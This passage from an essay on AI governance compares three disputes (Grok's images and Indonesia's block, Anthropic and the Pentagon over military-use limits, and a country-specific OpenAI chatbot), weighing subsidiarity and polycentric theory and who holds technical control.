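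Nobody has publicly tested these rules in a serious conflict between OpenAI and a government. For now, OpenAI decides what a local version can do because it controls the technology, though the government can keep that version out of the country. *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (Nangoy, 2026) reports that Indonesia blocked Grok in January in the name of human rights and dignity. The block won a commitment from X to comply with Indonesian law. Another government could threaten a block to stop a chatbot from discussing the opposition.

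### How the three disputes compare

| Dispute | What a principle excluded | What the principles left open | What has settled it so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | Letting X and its users decide for the person in the photo | Which government or international body should set the rule | X's technical control, under pressure from blocks and investigations |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | A ban across the whole government, if a narrower measure would protect the military | Who should set limits on military uses | Statutes, court rulings and purchasing power |
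| A chatbot for one country | Government control of an adult's private settings without a strong reason | Who represents the country, and which omissions go too far | OpenAI's technical control, within the limits of market access |

All the exclusions come from subsidiarity, but each also has other grounds. Consent protects the woman in the photo, Anthropic's lawyer found a legal duty to use less intrusive measures, and ordinary liberalism protects an adult's private choices. In these disputes, subsidiarity's burden of argument works best when the smaller unit is a single adult, because nobody has to ask who speaks for her.

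Polycentric theory ruled out none of the main options, but it helped explain their effects. Several regulators could put pressure on X at once, and the Pentagon could lose in one court and still keep its designation in force under another statute. A citizen with a localised chatbot may have no effective backup, even with two powerful bodies involved, if both have agreed to the same restriction.

Technical control mattered in all three cases, but it gave the developers different amounts of power because governments had different alternatives. The Pentagon can pay another company to supply a model without Anthropic's limits. Indonesia could cut X off from Indonesian users, but it couldn't change Grok. Estonia could turn down OpenAI's local version of ChatGPT, but its students would then have to use another developer's local version or go without one.
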